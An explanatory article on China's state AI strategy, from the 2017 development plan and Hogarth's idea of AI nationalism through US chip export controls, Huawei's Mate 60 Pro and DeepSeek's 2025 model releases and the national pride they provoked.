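# China's state AI strategy and drive for self-reliance as AI nationalism

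## The 2017 plan and Hogarth's idea of AI nationalism

China's state AI strategy is the set of plans, funds and rules with which the Chinese government tries to make the country a leader in artificial intelligence. Its founding document is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan), which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017 with the goal of reaching world-leading levels by 2030. The leadership's other main aim is self-reliance, which means making key technologies at home so that no foreign government can cut them off. This has become more important as US export controls, which require a licence to sell listed technology, have limited the chips Chinese buyers can choose from. Companies do most of the work, and the best known abroad is DeepSeek, whose models drew worldwide attention in January 2025.

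In *AI Nationalism* (June 2018), the investor Ian Hogarth expected governments with such ambitions to protect, fund and steer their own AI industries to gain on rivals. He called this AI nationalism, and thought China was "way out ahead of everyone else" in having a strategy for it.

### Hogarth's prediction

Hogarth's argument starts from instability. Machine learning, the technique behind modern AI, would create vast new businesses and destroy millions of jobs, and the country that invested most effectively might end up the strongest economically. It would also change warfare, through cyberattack and autonomous weapons, so that an early and aggressive investor might gain military supremacy. He suspected that the deepest disturbance would come from science itself: a state with a lead in general-purpose AI might, for example, be first to build a working fusion reactor. Governments would feel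 forced to respond, and he listed nine things they can do, roughly in order of how common each had been over the previous decade:

1. fund machine-learning research and universities;
2. shape standards and regulation to suit domestic concerns and companies;
3. subsidise venture capital;
4. invest directly in key companies;
5. become a key customer of domestic AI companies;
6. stop foreign companies from buying them;
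7. stop foreign investors from taking stakes in them;
8. stop them from forming partnerships with foreign companies;
9. nationalise the most important ones.

He expected much more activity towards the bottom of the list over the next few years.

These companies are usually called national champions, meaning firms that a state backs as its leading competitors in an industry. Hogarth's term, "domestic champion", is broader and covers any global commercial leader in AI headquartered in a particular country, whether or not the government helped it succeed. He counted domestic champions only in China, such as Baidu, and in the United States, such as Google.

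Hogarth predicted all this but did not welcome it. He called nationalism "a dangerous path" and hoped that AI would become a global public good, like GPS. In the meantime, he favoured a kind of "AI Patriotism" for smaller countries, borrowing George Orwell's distinction between patriotism, which is defensive, and nationalism, which is a desire for power. Orwell's distinction concerns motive, but Hogarth's nine actions describe conduct, so they don't show which of the two a government is practising. A government could take every step on the list defensively, because it feared being cut off.

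The 2017 plan plays a small part in Hogarth's essay. It heads a list of six Chinese efforts, gets one line in a chronology of the "arms race" (a phrase he uses mostly figuratively), and is mentioned briefly in his discussion of semiconductors. He does not treat it as the event that started the race. The closest thing to a shock in the chronology is the 2016 defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol by AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind. Sixty million people watched live, and Hogarth calls it a "Sputnik Moment" for China. The state's semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, predates both the plan and the match. It began in 2014 with 138 billion yuan ($21.9 billion) and grew in later rounds. Hogarth considers the fund important because chips are arguably the weakest link in China's strategy, with annual imports of semiconductor-related products at $260 billion, more than the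 country spent on oil. His "canonical example" of the coming politics, however, is Google's £400 million purchase of DeepMind in 2014. He wonders whether the UK should have blocked the sale or might still reverse it.

### What the State Council wrote

The plan opens with the claim that AI "has become a new focus of international competition", as translated in *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese digital policy. The State Council reasoned that the major developed countries were already treating AI as a way to strengthen their competitiveness and security, and that China, facing a more complex security situation than before, had to seize the initiative. Hogarth published a similar argument a year later. The pages that follow focus more on domestic uses, presenting AI as a new engine for a slowing economy and a help with an ageing population, medical care,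 pensions and the courts. They also present it as an instrument of control that can help maintain "social stability" by detecting changes in group psychology early.

The 2017 plan claimed that China ranked second in the world for papers and patents and led in voice and visual recognition. It also conceded that the country lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms, key equipment and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers. AI chips are processors built for training, which means building a model from data, or for inference, which means running the finished model for users. In 2017 the big Chinese technology companies relied on foreign AI chips.

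The plan then sets three dates, each with a technical goal and a sum of money.

| Year | Technical goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels worldwide | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications at world-leading levels | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

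### From document to action

A State Council plan works mostly as a signal. Ministries write their own plans to fit it, provinces and cities add money and land, and companies accept roles in it. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), by Paul Triolo and Jimmy Goodrich for New America, describes the first months of this process. In September 2017 the State Council set up an implementation office under the Ministry of Science and Technology, with 15 other agencies taking part and three seats for military organisations. An advisory committee followed in November, and five of its 27 members came from companies. The science ministry controls most central research money, but the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, can give grants to companies quickly, and its list for 2018 included 14 AI projects.

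The most concrete document was the industry ministry's three-year action plan of December 2017, which, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), contains targets that an engineer could test. By 2020, face-recognition systems were to detect more than 97% of faces in complex moving scenes, and Chinese speech recognition was to reach an average accuracy of 96%. Medical imaging systems were to find over 95% of certain common diseases while missing fewer than 1%. For training in data centres, the ministry wanted a Chinese chip capable of 128 trillion calculations a second at 16-bit precision, and more than a trillion a second per watt.

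Other parts of the government followed. The Ministry of Education's *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* (2018) aimed to increase the number of AI graduates and improve university courses by 2030. The 2020 call for proposals for the national AI research programme, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, set researchers the goal of first catching up and then leading.

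Cities competed through their own AI initiatives. Shanghai issued a plan in November 2017 and a month later signed an agreement with 15 leading AI organisations to form a cluster in the city. A development zone in Wuhan promised 200 million yuan a year for recruitment and innovation. Beijing announced an AI park in its Mentougou district, but sources differ on the city's plans. Hogarth counted a $2 billion Beijing park among the signs of China's commitment, while Triolo and Goodrich saw no major resources behind the Mentougou scheme and expected AI companies to prefer districts where the industry was already present.

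The same disagreement applies to the choice of champions. In November 2017 the science ministry named four companies to a "national team" and gave each a field: Baidu took self-driving vehicles, Alibaba smart cities, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek voice recognition. Hogarth cited Baidu's and Tencent's fields as evidence that the state was directing its champions. Triolo and Goodrich, in the New America essay, pointed out that all four companies had already been working in these fields, and that officials "appear keen to take credit for them". On their account the government was benefiting from private investment already under way. They ranked the big internet companies first among the forces behind that investment and spin-offs from state research institutes last. They expected the government to help mainly through purchasing, the fifth action on Hogarth's list, once cities began to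 buy smart-city systems.

### A plan to dominate?

Many readers outside China took the plan as a bid for domination. Even Triolo and Goodrich, who were sceptical of it, summarised it in a table as a roadmap "to dominate AI sector globally by 2030". This reading rests partly on the translation of one phrase. In DigiChina's translation, China is to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The state newspaper's version, in China Daily's *人工智能规划(réngōngzhìnéng guīhuà)*, has "one of the major" centres, and Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines on Developing AI, Targets USD222 Billion Industry by 2020* has "a global innovation center". The Chinese adjective, *zhuyao*, can mean "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles, so none of these is a plain mistranslation. But the choice affects only how many centres there may be. The State Council wanted China at the front under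 any of these translations, since the same sentence of the plan sets the goal of world-leading theory, technology and applications, and a later line refers to "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology".

It was less clear that the state meant to get there by command. One of the plan's four basic principles, "Market-Dominant", tells officials to "follow the rules of the market" and leaves the choice of technical direction mainly to companies, with government confined to planning, support, regulation and the like. Another, "Open-Source and Open", begins "Advocate the concept of open-source sharing". These are real commitments, but they fit awkwardly with other parts of the plan. The open-source principle also calls for civilian and military researchers to share their results, and a third principle praises the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings".

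The translators disagreed about how seriously to take the plan. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) collects their separate assessments. Rogier Creemers, of the Leiden Asia Centre, thought the plan was no moonshot because it lacked a single clear objective. He compared it to a list for Santa, with little about how to achieve its goals beyond spending money. He also thought it was wrong to see the plan merely as "a Chinese ploy for world domination" when its drafters were mainly worried about problems at home. Triolo and Graham Webster saw a bureaucratic motive as well, since the science ministry was losing influence and AI was a way to stay relevant. Elsa Kania took the plan's ambition more seriously. Its detailed research agenda and the funding behind it persuaded her that China might surpass the United States, and she expected the Chinese armed forces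 to draw on civilian advances.

Jeffrey Ding, whose report *Deciphering China's AI Dream* Hogarth quotes, was cautious for a different reason, which was that the Chinese and American industries were entangled. Between 2016 and 2017, US-backed share deals in Chinese start-ups rose from 5 to 20 and Chinese-backed deals in American ones from 19 to 31, and a foreign company, Naspers, owned a third of Tencent. Ding also observed that China saw itself as behind the United States in AI policy and was trying to catch up. Triolo and Goodrich doubted the plan's reach on practical grounds. Earlier national drives for the "internet of things" and "big data" seemed to have petered out, and the only Chinese graphics processor designer that the Big Fund had backed was about ten years behind the leaders.

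China's policies in 2017 and 2018 fit the upper half of Hogarth's list of nine actions well, which covers research money, standards, investment and public purchasing. They fit much less well with another action on the list, blocking deals. The State Council encouraged foreign AI companies to open research centres in China and Chinese ones to buy companies abroad, and the Chinese arms of IBM and Intel helped to draft the official white paper on AI standards. In Hogarth's chronology, it was the United States and France that were stopping or restricting takeovers. But he argued that decades of protectionism had given China its large technology companies, which may be why it had less need of new barriers.

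### The score on the money targets

By the official count, China has beaten all three targets for the core industry. The market research firm iResearch (2021) put it at over 150 billion yuan in 2020, as planned. *Scale of China's AI industry over 578b yuan in 2023* (Yan, 2024) reported growth of 13.9% to 578.4 billion yuan, so the industry had passed the 2025 target by 2022. In March 2026 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, announced a figure above 1.2 trillion yuan for 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026), which exceeded the 2030 target five years early. *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) also reported above 1.2 trillion yuan in December 2026. It gave a higher number of companies than Li did (over 6,600, against 6,200), but its yuan figure looks like the one for 2025 repeated.

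These figures do not form one series. The 1.2 trillion matches a forecast by CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry. According to CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), the industry grew by 24% to over 900 billion yuan in 2024, which implies about 726 billion for 2023, a quarter more than the figure Yan reported. Ma (2026), in *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*, reported that a second institute affiliated with the same ministry estimated 4.77 trillion yuan for 2025, about four times CAICT's figure, for what it calls the core industries of the "smart economy". The second institute's 2030 forecast for that core exceeds the 10 trillion yuan that the head of the state planning agency has given as a minimum for all AI-related industries, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026).

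City totals raise the same doubt. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) claims more than 550 billion yuan for that city, and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026) sets the same figure as a target for 2026. If those were shares of CAICT's total, they would leave very little for Shenzhen and Hangzhou, where Tencent and Alibaba are based.

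"Core industry" therefore has no single fixed meaning, which makes the "five years early" claim uncertain. China will probably still meet the target ahead of the plan. If the lower series that Yan reported kept growing at 13.9% a year, it would reach about 750 billion yuan in 2025 and pass a trillion in 2028. But size in yuan is a poor measure of progress toward the technical goal, since an industry can grow large using foreign chips.

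The government itself has moved away from the measure. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a new top-level AI policy, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), or the "AI+" opinions. Its headline goals are for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach over 70% adoption by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. None of these goals is set in yuan.

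## US export controls and the turn to Chinese-made chips, 2018 to 2024

In its 2017 plan, the Chinese government admitted several weaknesses, including high-end chips. CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) draws on four trips that a researcher from the Washington think tank made to China in the second half of 2018. The weaknesses that came up most often in meetings on those trips were top talent, technical standards, software platforms and semiconductors. Over the next six years the US government restricted one part of the chip supply after another, and semiconductors moved to the centre of China's strategy.

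### ZTE and Huawei

Before 2018, US policy let companies sell China a wide range of chip products and services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The first big shock involved ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment manufacturer that had pleaded guilty to selling US technology to Iran and then broke the terms of its plea deal. On 16 April 2018, the US Commerce Department barred ZTE from buying American technology, including chips, for seven years, according to Zhou's *When the Chips are Down* (2018), published in the state magazine Beijing Review. ZTE was soon close to bankruptcy. The ban ended after 88 days, and DigiChina's *China's Efforts to Build the Semiconductors at AI's Core* credits the company's survival to an appeal from Xi Jinping to Donald Trump.

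Senior Chinese officials met the week of the ZTE ban to discuss how to speed up chip development, according to a Reuters report carried by Firstpost. Ten days after the ban, Xi gave a speech on technological independence at the Three Gorges Dam (Schrader, 2018, *UK, Japan Companies Help China to Counter US's Tech Leverage*). In October he told the Politburo that China must keep core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". A month later, in a lecture on AI to the standing committee of China's legislature, the computer scientist Tan Tieniu called the ban a "disaster" and urged China to learn its lesson about importing high-end chips and basic software (Tan, 2018, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*).

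In July 2018 SMIC, China's leading foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs), had only just mastered the 28-nanometre process node. Process nodes are generations of chip manufacturing named in nanometres, and a smaller number means more densely packed transistors. Caixin Global's *The Wake-Up Call for China’s Chip Industry* (2018) put SMIC at least five to ten years behind its foreign rivals.

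In late 2018 only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7-nanometre processors, and both companies designed their own and had the Taiwanese foundry TSMC make them. Huawei's ability to design chips explains why it took longer to cut off than ZTE. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before selling it American goods. The stated reason was again Iran. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes how little the listing achieved at first. American chipmakers could still sell Huawei many of the chips they made outside the United States, and Huawei's design subsidiary, HiSilicon, replaced others with its own designs, which TSMC manufactured.

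In May 2020 the department closed that route by extending its "foreign direct product rule", under which the US claims control over goods that foreigners make with American technology. TSMC relied heavily on American machines, so it now needed a US licence to make HiSilicon's chips. In August the department extended the rule again to cover any chip made with such machines and sold to Huawei, whoever designed it. The Congressional Research Service (2022) pointed out that other Chinese companies could still use TSMC. Huawei's revenue fell 28.5% between 2020 and 2021. It sold 240 million phones in 2019, and in early 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million that year.

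The 2020 rule also stopped production of Huawei's AI chips. Huawei had launched its first training chip, the Ascend 910, in 2019 and rated it at 256 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That was twice the speed the industry ministry had asked for in its 2017 action plan, and a year early. Huawei designed the chip, but the Taiwanese company TSMC made it, so from May 2020 Huawei had to rely on its stockpile.

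### How the chip thresholds work

Until 2022 the controls targeted particular companies. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted sales of AI chips to all of China. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence only for chips that met both of two criteria.

The first test was processing power, calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in the numbers it works with. The limit was 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit. Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from changing the result by quoting a different precision, since 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 600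 trillion at 8 bits both come to 4,800.

The other test was how fast the chip could exchange data with other chips, with a limit of 600 gigabytes a second. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must keep passing results to each other, so slow links leave processors idle.

The controls covered only chips that met both tests, so Nvidia could keep selling to China by designing chips that failed one. It made two versions for China, the A800 and the H800, with the same processing power as the A100 and the more advanced H100 but with link speeds below the limit. The A800 was legal to sell even though its score of 4,992 was above the processing limit. According to CSIS, the slower links reportedly reduced performance by 10 to 30% when Chinese developers trained large models, which a company with enough money could make up for by buying more chips. CSIS's industry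 sources expected the loss to grow as models did.

The Bureau of Industry and Security responded with a new rule on 17 October 2023 (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Releases Texts of New Chip Export Control Rules*, 2023), and the rule took effect a month later. The bureau explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training as the controlled ones. It dropped the link test and kept the limit of 4,800, now under the name "total processing performance". The A800 and H800 therefore needed licences, which the bureau would refuse by default.

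Dropping the link test would have left another loophole, since three chips that score 1,600 each have the same combined power as one that scores 4,800. The bureau therefore added a measure called performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. A data-centre chip that scored 1,600 or more now faced the strictest controls if its density was at least 5.92. A chip that scores exactly 1,600 meets that threshold if its area is about 270 square millimetres or less. Less dense chips fell into a lower tier, where the seller had to notify the bureau in advance.

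The 2022 rule also covered chip production, because a ban on chip sales would achieve little if China could buy the machines to make its own. American companies could no longer knowingly supply Chinese factories that made logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) at 16 nanometres or below, and American citizens needed a licence to help those factories.

US export controls did not cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM) until 2 December 2024. HBM consists of stacked memory chips with thousands of short connections to the processor. Manufacturers place it beside AI processors because these work faster than ordinary memory can supply data. Most of the world's supply comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, and Huawei was buying mainly from Samsung. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains that the new rule restricted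 HBM that transfers more than 3.3 gigabytes a second for each square millimetre of its area. In practice, this left China with HBM2, a type from 2016, and barred it from buying even that for AI chips. The foreign direct product rule applied the ban to the two Korean companies as well, since both use American machines.

### Money and language

The Chinese state had been spending on chips since well before the ZTE case, including 138.7 billion yuan in the Big Fund's first round. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that the State Council issued in May 2015, aimed to reduce dependence on foreign technology across many industries and then win a share of world markets. According to CNAS, the plan called for domestic production to meet 80% of the country's semiconductor demand by 2030. Estimates of progress differ. China's semiconductor industry association expected the share to rise from 29%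 in 2014 to 49% by the end of 2019, mostly in less advanced products. The Hoover Institution counted only companies headquartered in China and put their output at about 6.6% of consumption in 2021.

The fund grew as the controls tightened. Its second round closed in 2019 at about 204 billion yuan, well below the 300 billion that press reports had given in 2018. The third, in May 2024, came to 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), slightly more than the first two together. From September 2023, chip companies could also deduct 120% of their research spending from taxable income. CSIS estimates total government support for self-sufficiency at more than $100 billion.

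Chinese leaders' language also became more urgent. In October 2022, the month of the first nationwide chip controls, Xi told the Communist Party's congress that China must "win the battle" in core technologies (Foreign Policy Research Institute, *China's Defiant Chip Strategy*, 2024). Chinese officials use the term *kabozi*, usually translated as "chokepoint", for technologies that let foreigners grip China by the neck. American politicians use "chokepoint" in the same sense. A House Foreign Affairs Committee report (2024) applies it to areas where China relies on the United States or other countries for foundational technology, such as semiconductors.

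In March 2023, according to CSIS, the government reportedly put Huawei, SMIC and two makers of chip equipment at the centre of a new self-reliance programme, with Huawei effectively in charge. This is closer to Hogarth's idea of AI nationalism than the "national team" of 2017, whose members were given fields they already worked in, because the state was now investing directly and a leading company had influence over policy. However, Hogarth's list of nine actions does not include withholding a country's own products from a rival, as the United States was doing. The Chinese measures were partly a defence against this, so they arguably also count as what he called patriotism.

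### The Mate 60 Pro

On 29 August 2023, while the US commerce secretary was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro phone. Its main processor was a 7-nanometre chip designed by HiSilicon and made by SMIC. American officials had tried since 2020 to stop SMIC from getting past 10 nanometres, and the 2022 rule was meant to push Chinese factories back to technology less advanced than 14 nanometres.

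SMIC managed this without the most advanced lithography machines. Lithography uses light to print a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of complete EUV machines, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China under an understanding with Washington that reportedly dates from early 2020. SMIC has older machines that use deep ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength. A single exposure is too coarse for the densest parts of a 7-nanometre chip, so engineers split the pattern into several coarser ones and print them one after another, each filling gaps in the last. TSMC had already used this technique, called multipatterning, to mass-produce 7-nanometre chips without EUV by 2018.

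The extra exposures take time and create more chances for error, which lowers the yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work). Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC's yield was roughly 50%, while TSMC had reached 76% in its early 7-nanometre production in 2017. If a wafer holds 550 phone chips and costs $10,000, as CSIS assumes, each working chip would cost about $36 at SMIC's yield and $24 at TSMC's, a difference that a state can pay if it wants the chips badly enough.

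AI chips are harder to make because they are much larger. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that yield, the share of chips that work, falls exponentially with area when defects are spread evenly. Under this simple model, a process with a 50% yield would have a yield of only 25% if the chips were twice as large.

The Mate 60 Pro also fell short of self-reliance. No factory makes 7-nanometre chips without American technology, and CSIS thought Huawei had probably designed the phone's chip with pirated American software. The phone's memory came from SK Hynix, which said it had stopped dealing with Huawei. SMIC had bought most of its machines legally. Its Entity List entry of December 2020 placed strict limits only on equipment "uniquely required" for 10 nanometres and below. Almost no equipment fits that description, since factories can sometimes reuse 90% or more of their tools from one node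 to the next. Japan and the Netherlands did not restrict exports of chipmaking machines until July and September 2023. In June and July 2023, China imported $5.0 billion worth of these machines, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

### Did the controls cause the drive for self-reliance?

Some observers expected from the start that American pressure would help China's chip industry. In Axios' *ZTE sanctions might strengthen Chinese tech* (2018), Jim Lewis, a former Commerce Department official, said the Trump administration had probably not thought twice about the ZTE ban, but it would have "real effects". On the Chinese side, the Beijing Review editorial *In the Face of Adversity* (2018) said the ban had "awakened China to a harsh reality".

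Companies' behavior is the best evidence for this view. From about 2019, YMTC, a memory chip maker, had more than 800 staff working full time for two years to remove American suppliers from its supply chain. Chinese equipment makers raised their share of the home market from 8.5% in 2020 to 25% in the first ten months of 2022, though mostly with tools for making older generations of chips. Companies that could still buy American products usually did. Nvidia had an estimated 95% of AI chip sales in China in 2022, helped by CUDA, the software that most AI developers had built their programs on.

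Others reply that the policy is older than the controls, and the dates support this. The Big Fund began in 2014, Made in China 2025 followed in 2015 and the AI plan in 2017. The slogan of "core, high and foundational" technologies, which Tan took up in his lecture, goes back to at least 2006. None of these can be a response to a ban in 2018. The Obama administration did restrict chip sales to Chinese supercomputing centres in early 2015, shortly before Made in China 2025 came out, but the Big Fund had already begun by then.

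China's actions and goals also had some influence on US export controls. The House committee argued that Chinese subsidies and technology theft left the United States no choice but to deny and delay. The Bureau of Industry and Security's reasons for the 2022 rule included the goal, set in China's 2017 plan, of leading the world in AI by 2030.

China's drive for self-reliance began before the controls, so they did not create it, but the dates are consistent with CSIS's weaker claim that self-sufficiency in chips was already a top industrial priority and became a top national security priority too after 2018. The dates cannot show how far China would have got if it had been free to keep buying abroad. The chip in the Mate 60 Pro shows how hard it is to separate the effects of the controls from those of the earlier drive. SMIC announced the Shanghai factory that makes its 7-nanometre chips in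 2017, before the ZTE ban, and was working on the process behind the phone's processor by early 2020, well before the nationwide controls. Huawei, however, had been having its best chips made in Taiwan, and it moved them to SMIC because the 2020 rule left it no better option.

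## DeepSeek's January 2025 releases as a national achievement

When Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro in 2023, the state-backed Global Times declared that Washington had failed in its "extreme crackdown" on China. In January 2025, many Chinese commentators drew the same conclusion from the success of DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek trained its models on American chips, whereas SMIC made the phone's processor in Shanghai.

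### A hedge fund's AI company

DeepSeek published a large language model called V3 in December 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that in the company's own tests it performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then two of the leading American models. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. DeepSeek also launched a free app in January, and by the 27th it had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's App Store. Technology shares fell around the world, and Nvidia lost about $593 billion of its market value in a day.

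DeepSeek built R1 on V3. It first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the longer process behind the final model. The engineers first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. Next they trained it on selected good answers, including ordinary writing, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and less harmful.

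DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades with mathematical models and that Liang Wenfeng co-founded in 2015. Liang told 暗涌Waves in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that the fund had created a separate company for large models because such models had no direct connection with finance. High-Flyer already had 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, more than any other Chinese company outside the technology giants. It funded DeepSeek entirely from its own balance sheet until 2026, according to Dina's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (2026).

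DeepSeek was therefore not a national champion when it released R1. It did not yet exist in 2017, when the science ministry chose its "national team", and the companies on that team had done less well. *DeepSeek*, a news feature on the University of Technology Sydney's website, reports that Chinese users had mocked Baidu's chatbot, Ernie. The state's clearest contribution was through education. Liang studied at Zhejiang University, and he said that the team behind V2, the previous model, was trained in China and consisted mostly of recent graduates and doctoral students from top universities. Funding universities is the first action on Hogarth's list, but it is very different from choosing a company to back.

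### Where the $5.6 million comes from

Much of the excitement was about the $5.6 million that DeepSeek was said to have spent on V3. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" calculates this figure by multiplying the hours that DeepSeek's Nvidia H800 chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage of training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
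| Extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each trillion took 180,000 chip hours, or 3.7 days on a cluster of 2,048 chips, so the main training stage lasted just under two months.

The report itself states that the total excludes earlier research and experiments. The total also excludes the cost of buying the chips, because it prices them as if DeepSeek had rented them. If each H800 cost $30,000, the cluster alone would have cost about $61 million. DeepSeek probably owned many more chips than the cluster contained. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which introduces and translates a July 2024 interview with Liang, cites a guess by the analyst Dylan Patel that the company had more than 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper family,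 which includes the H800 and chips that Nvidia could not sell to China. The total also excludes R1. DeepSeek later put the extra cost of training R1 at $294,000, in the version of its paper that *Nature* published in September 2025.

The $5.6 million figure is believable, though, as the price of a single training run. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, the model contains many small networks and runs only those that score as the best match for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so V3 needed 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is roughly 340 trillion operations a second per chip, about a third of what an H800 can do at 16-bit precision. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws,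 and Economics* (2025) uses a different formula and predicts 2.5 million hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. It concludes that V3 fits the known relationship between a model's size and its training cost.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better even though its training took 11 times as many GPU-hours (30.84 million) on the more capable H100. Most of the difference comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, but Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses.

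### "National destiny"

Reuters' *DeepSeek's global success received by Chinese with pride and glee* reports that bloggers, state media and ordinary people in China welcomed DeepSeek's success at the end of January. Some took it as a sign that the country was beating back American attempts to contain it. Chen Xi, a military affairs commentator, wrote on WeChat that US containment and sanctions in advanced technology had "completely failed".

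Others spoke of *guoyun*, or national destiny. The term comes from an old belief that tied the state's fortunes to the heavens and the rise and fall of dynasties. Afra's *DeepSeek and Destiny* traces its use for DeepSeek to Feng Ji, the creator of the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, who called DeepSeek a "national destiny-level technological achievement". Headline writers then asked whether the company could change the nation's destiny. During the Lunar New Year holiday, feng shui masters went to study Liang's ancestral home in Guangdong.

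The word had some official standing, since Xi Jinping told the Chinese Academy of Sciences in May 2018, a month after the ZTE ban, that reform "concerns national destiny". But Afra attributes the mood of 2025 largely to other causes, including the wish for reassurance after the pandemic and resentment at China's reputation as a copycat. The most popular statement attributed to Liang was fake. It modestly described DeepSeek's work as adding a few screws to the edifice of Chinese AI, and many people shared it as genuine while Liang stayed silent.

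Some of the cautions came from within China's political establishment. The Zhejiang provincial government's media office boasted in an essay that China could do whatever others could, and do it better, but it also criticised people for being too triumphant and asked readers to leave "the narrow prism of triumphalism". In February the political scientist Zheng Yongnian, who has advised Chinese leaders, warned against excessive nationalism.

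Liang's comments before DeepSeek became famous only partly fit the patriotic story, because he expressed a kind of national ambition but said little about defeating a rival. In the July 2024 interview, he said China had spent thirty years making money from other people's inventions and should "gradually become a contributor instead of freeriding". He saw the real gap with America as the difference between originality and imitation, rather than the one or two years people often cited. He wanted Chinese engineers to join a worldwide effort, and he credited Nvidia's lead to the whole Western technical community.

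### Whether the controls had failed

In the same interview, Liang said that money had "never been the problem" for DeepSeek and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". His statement weakens the argument that DeepSeek is proof the bans had no effect.

DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. V3 is therefore mainly evidence of a gap in the export rules that the US government had already closed by the time DeepSeek published the model. Buyers can keep using the chips they already bought for years, so any effect of the tighter rule was bound to be delayed.

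DeepSeek found ways around the H800's slow links. A mixture-of-experts model sends a lot of data between machines because the expert networks that a token needs may be on different ones. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that moves this data while the processors are calculating, so the processors spend little time waiting. If export controls were meant to completely prevent China from building models near the frontier, they failed. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reasonably concludes that such controls cannot completely prevent a country from doing so.

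The best evidence on the separate aim of slowing China down came later. In May 2026 Liang spoke to potential investors for nearly four hours, and a transcript leaked in July. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) noted that DeepSeek had not confirmed the transcript, but *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reported that an institution that had invested in the company said it was genuine. Liang attributed every visible difference between the Chinese and American industries, including talent, to computing power. He estimated that the largest American models used about 800 billion parameters at a time, compared with a few tens of billions in China. He said that training a model as large as the American ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and that DeepSeek could not afford it even if it spent 50 billion yuan.

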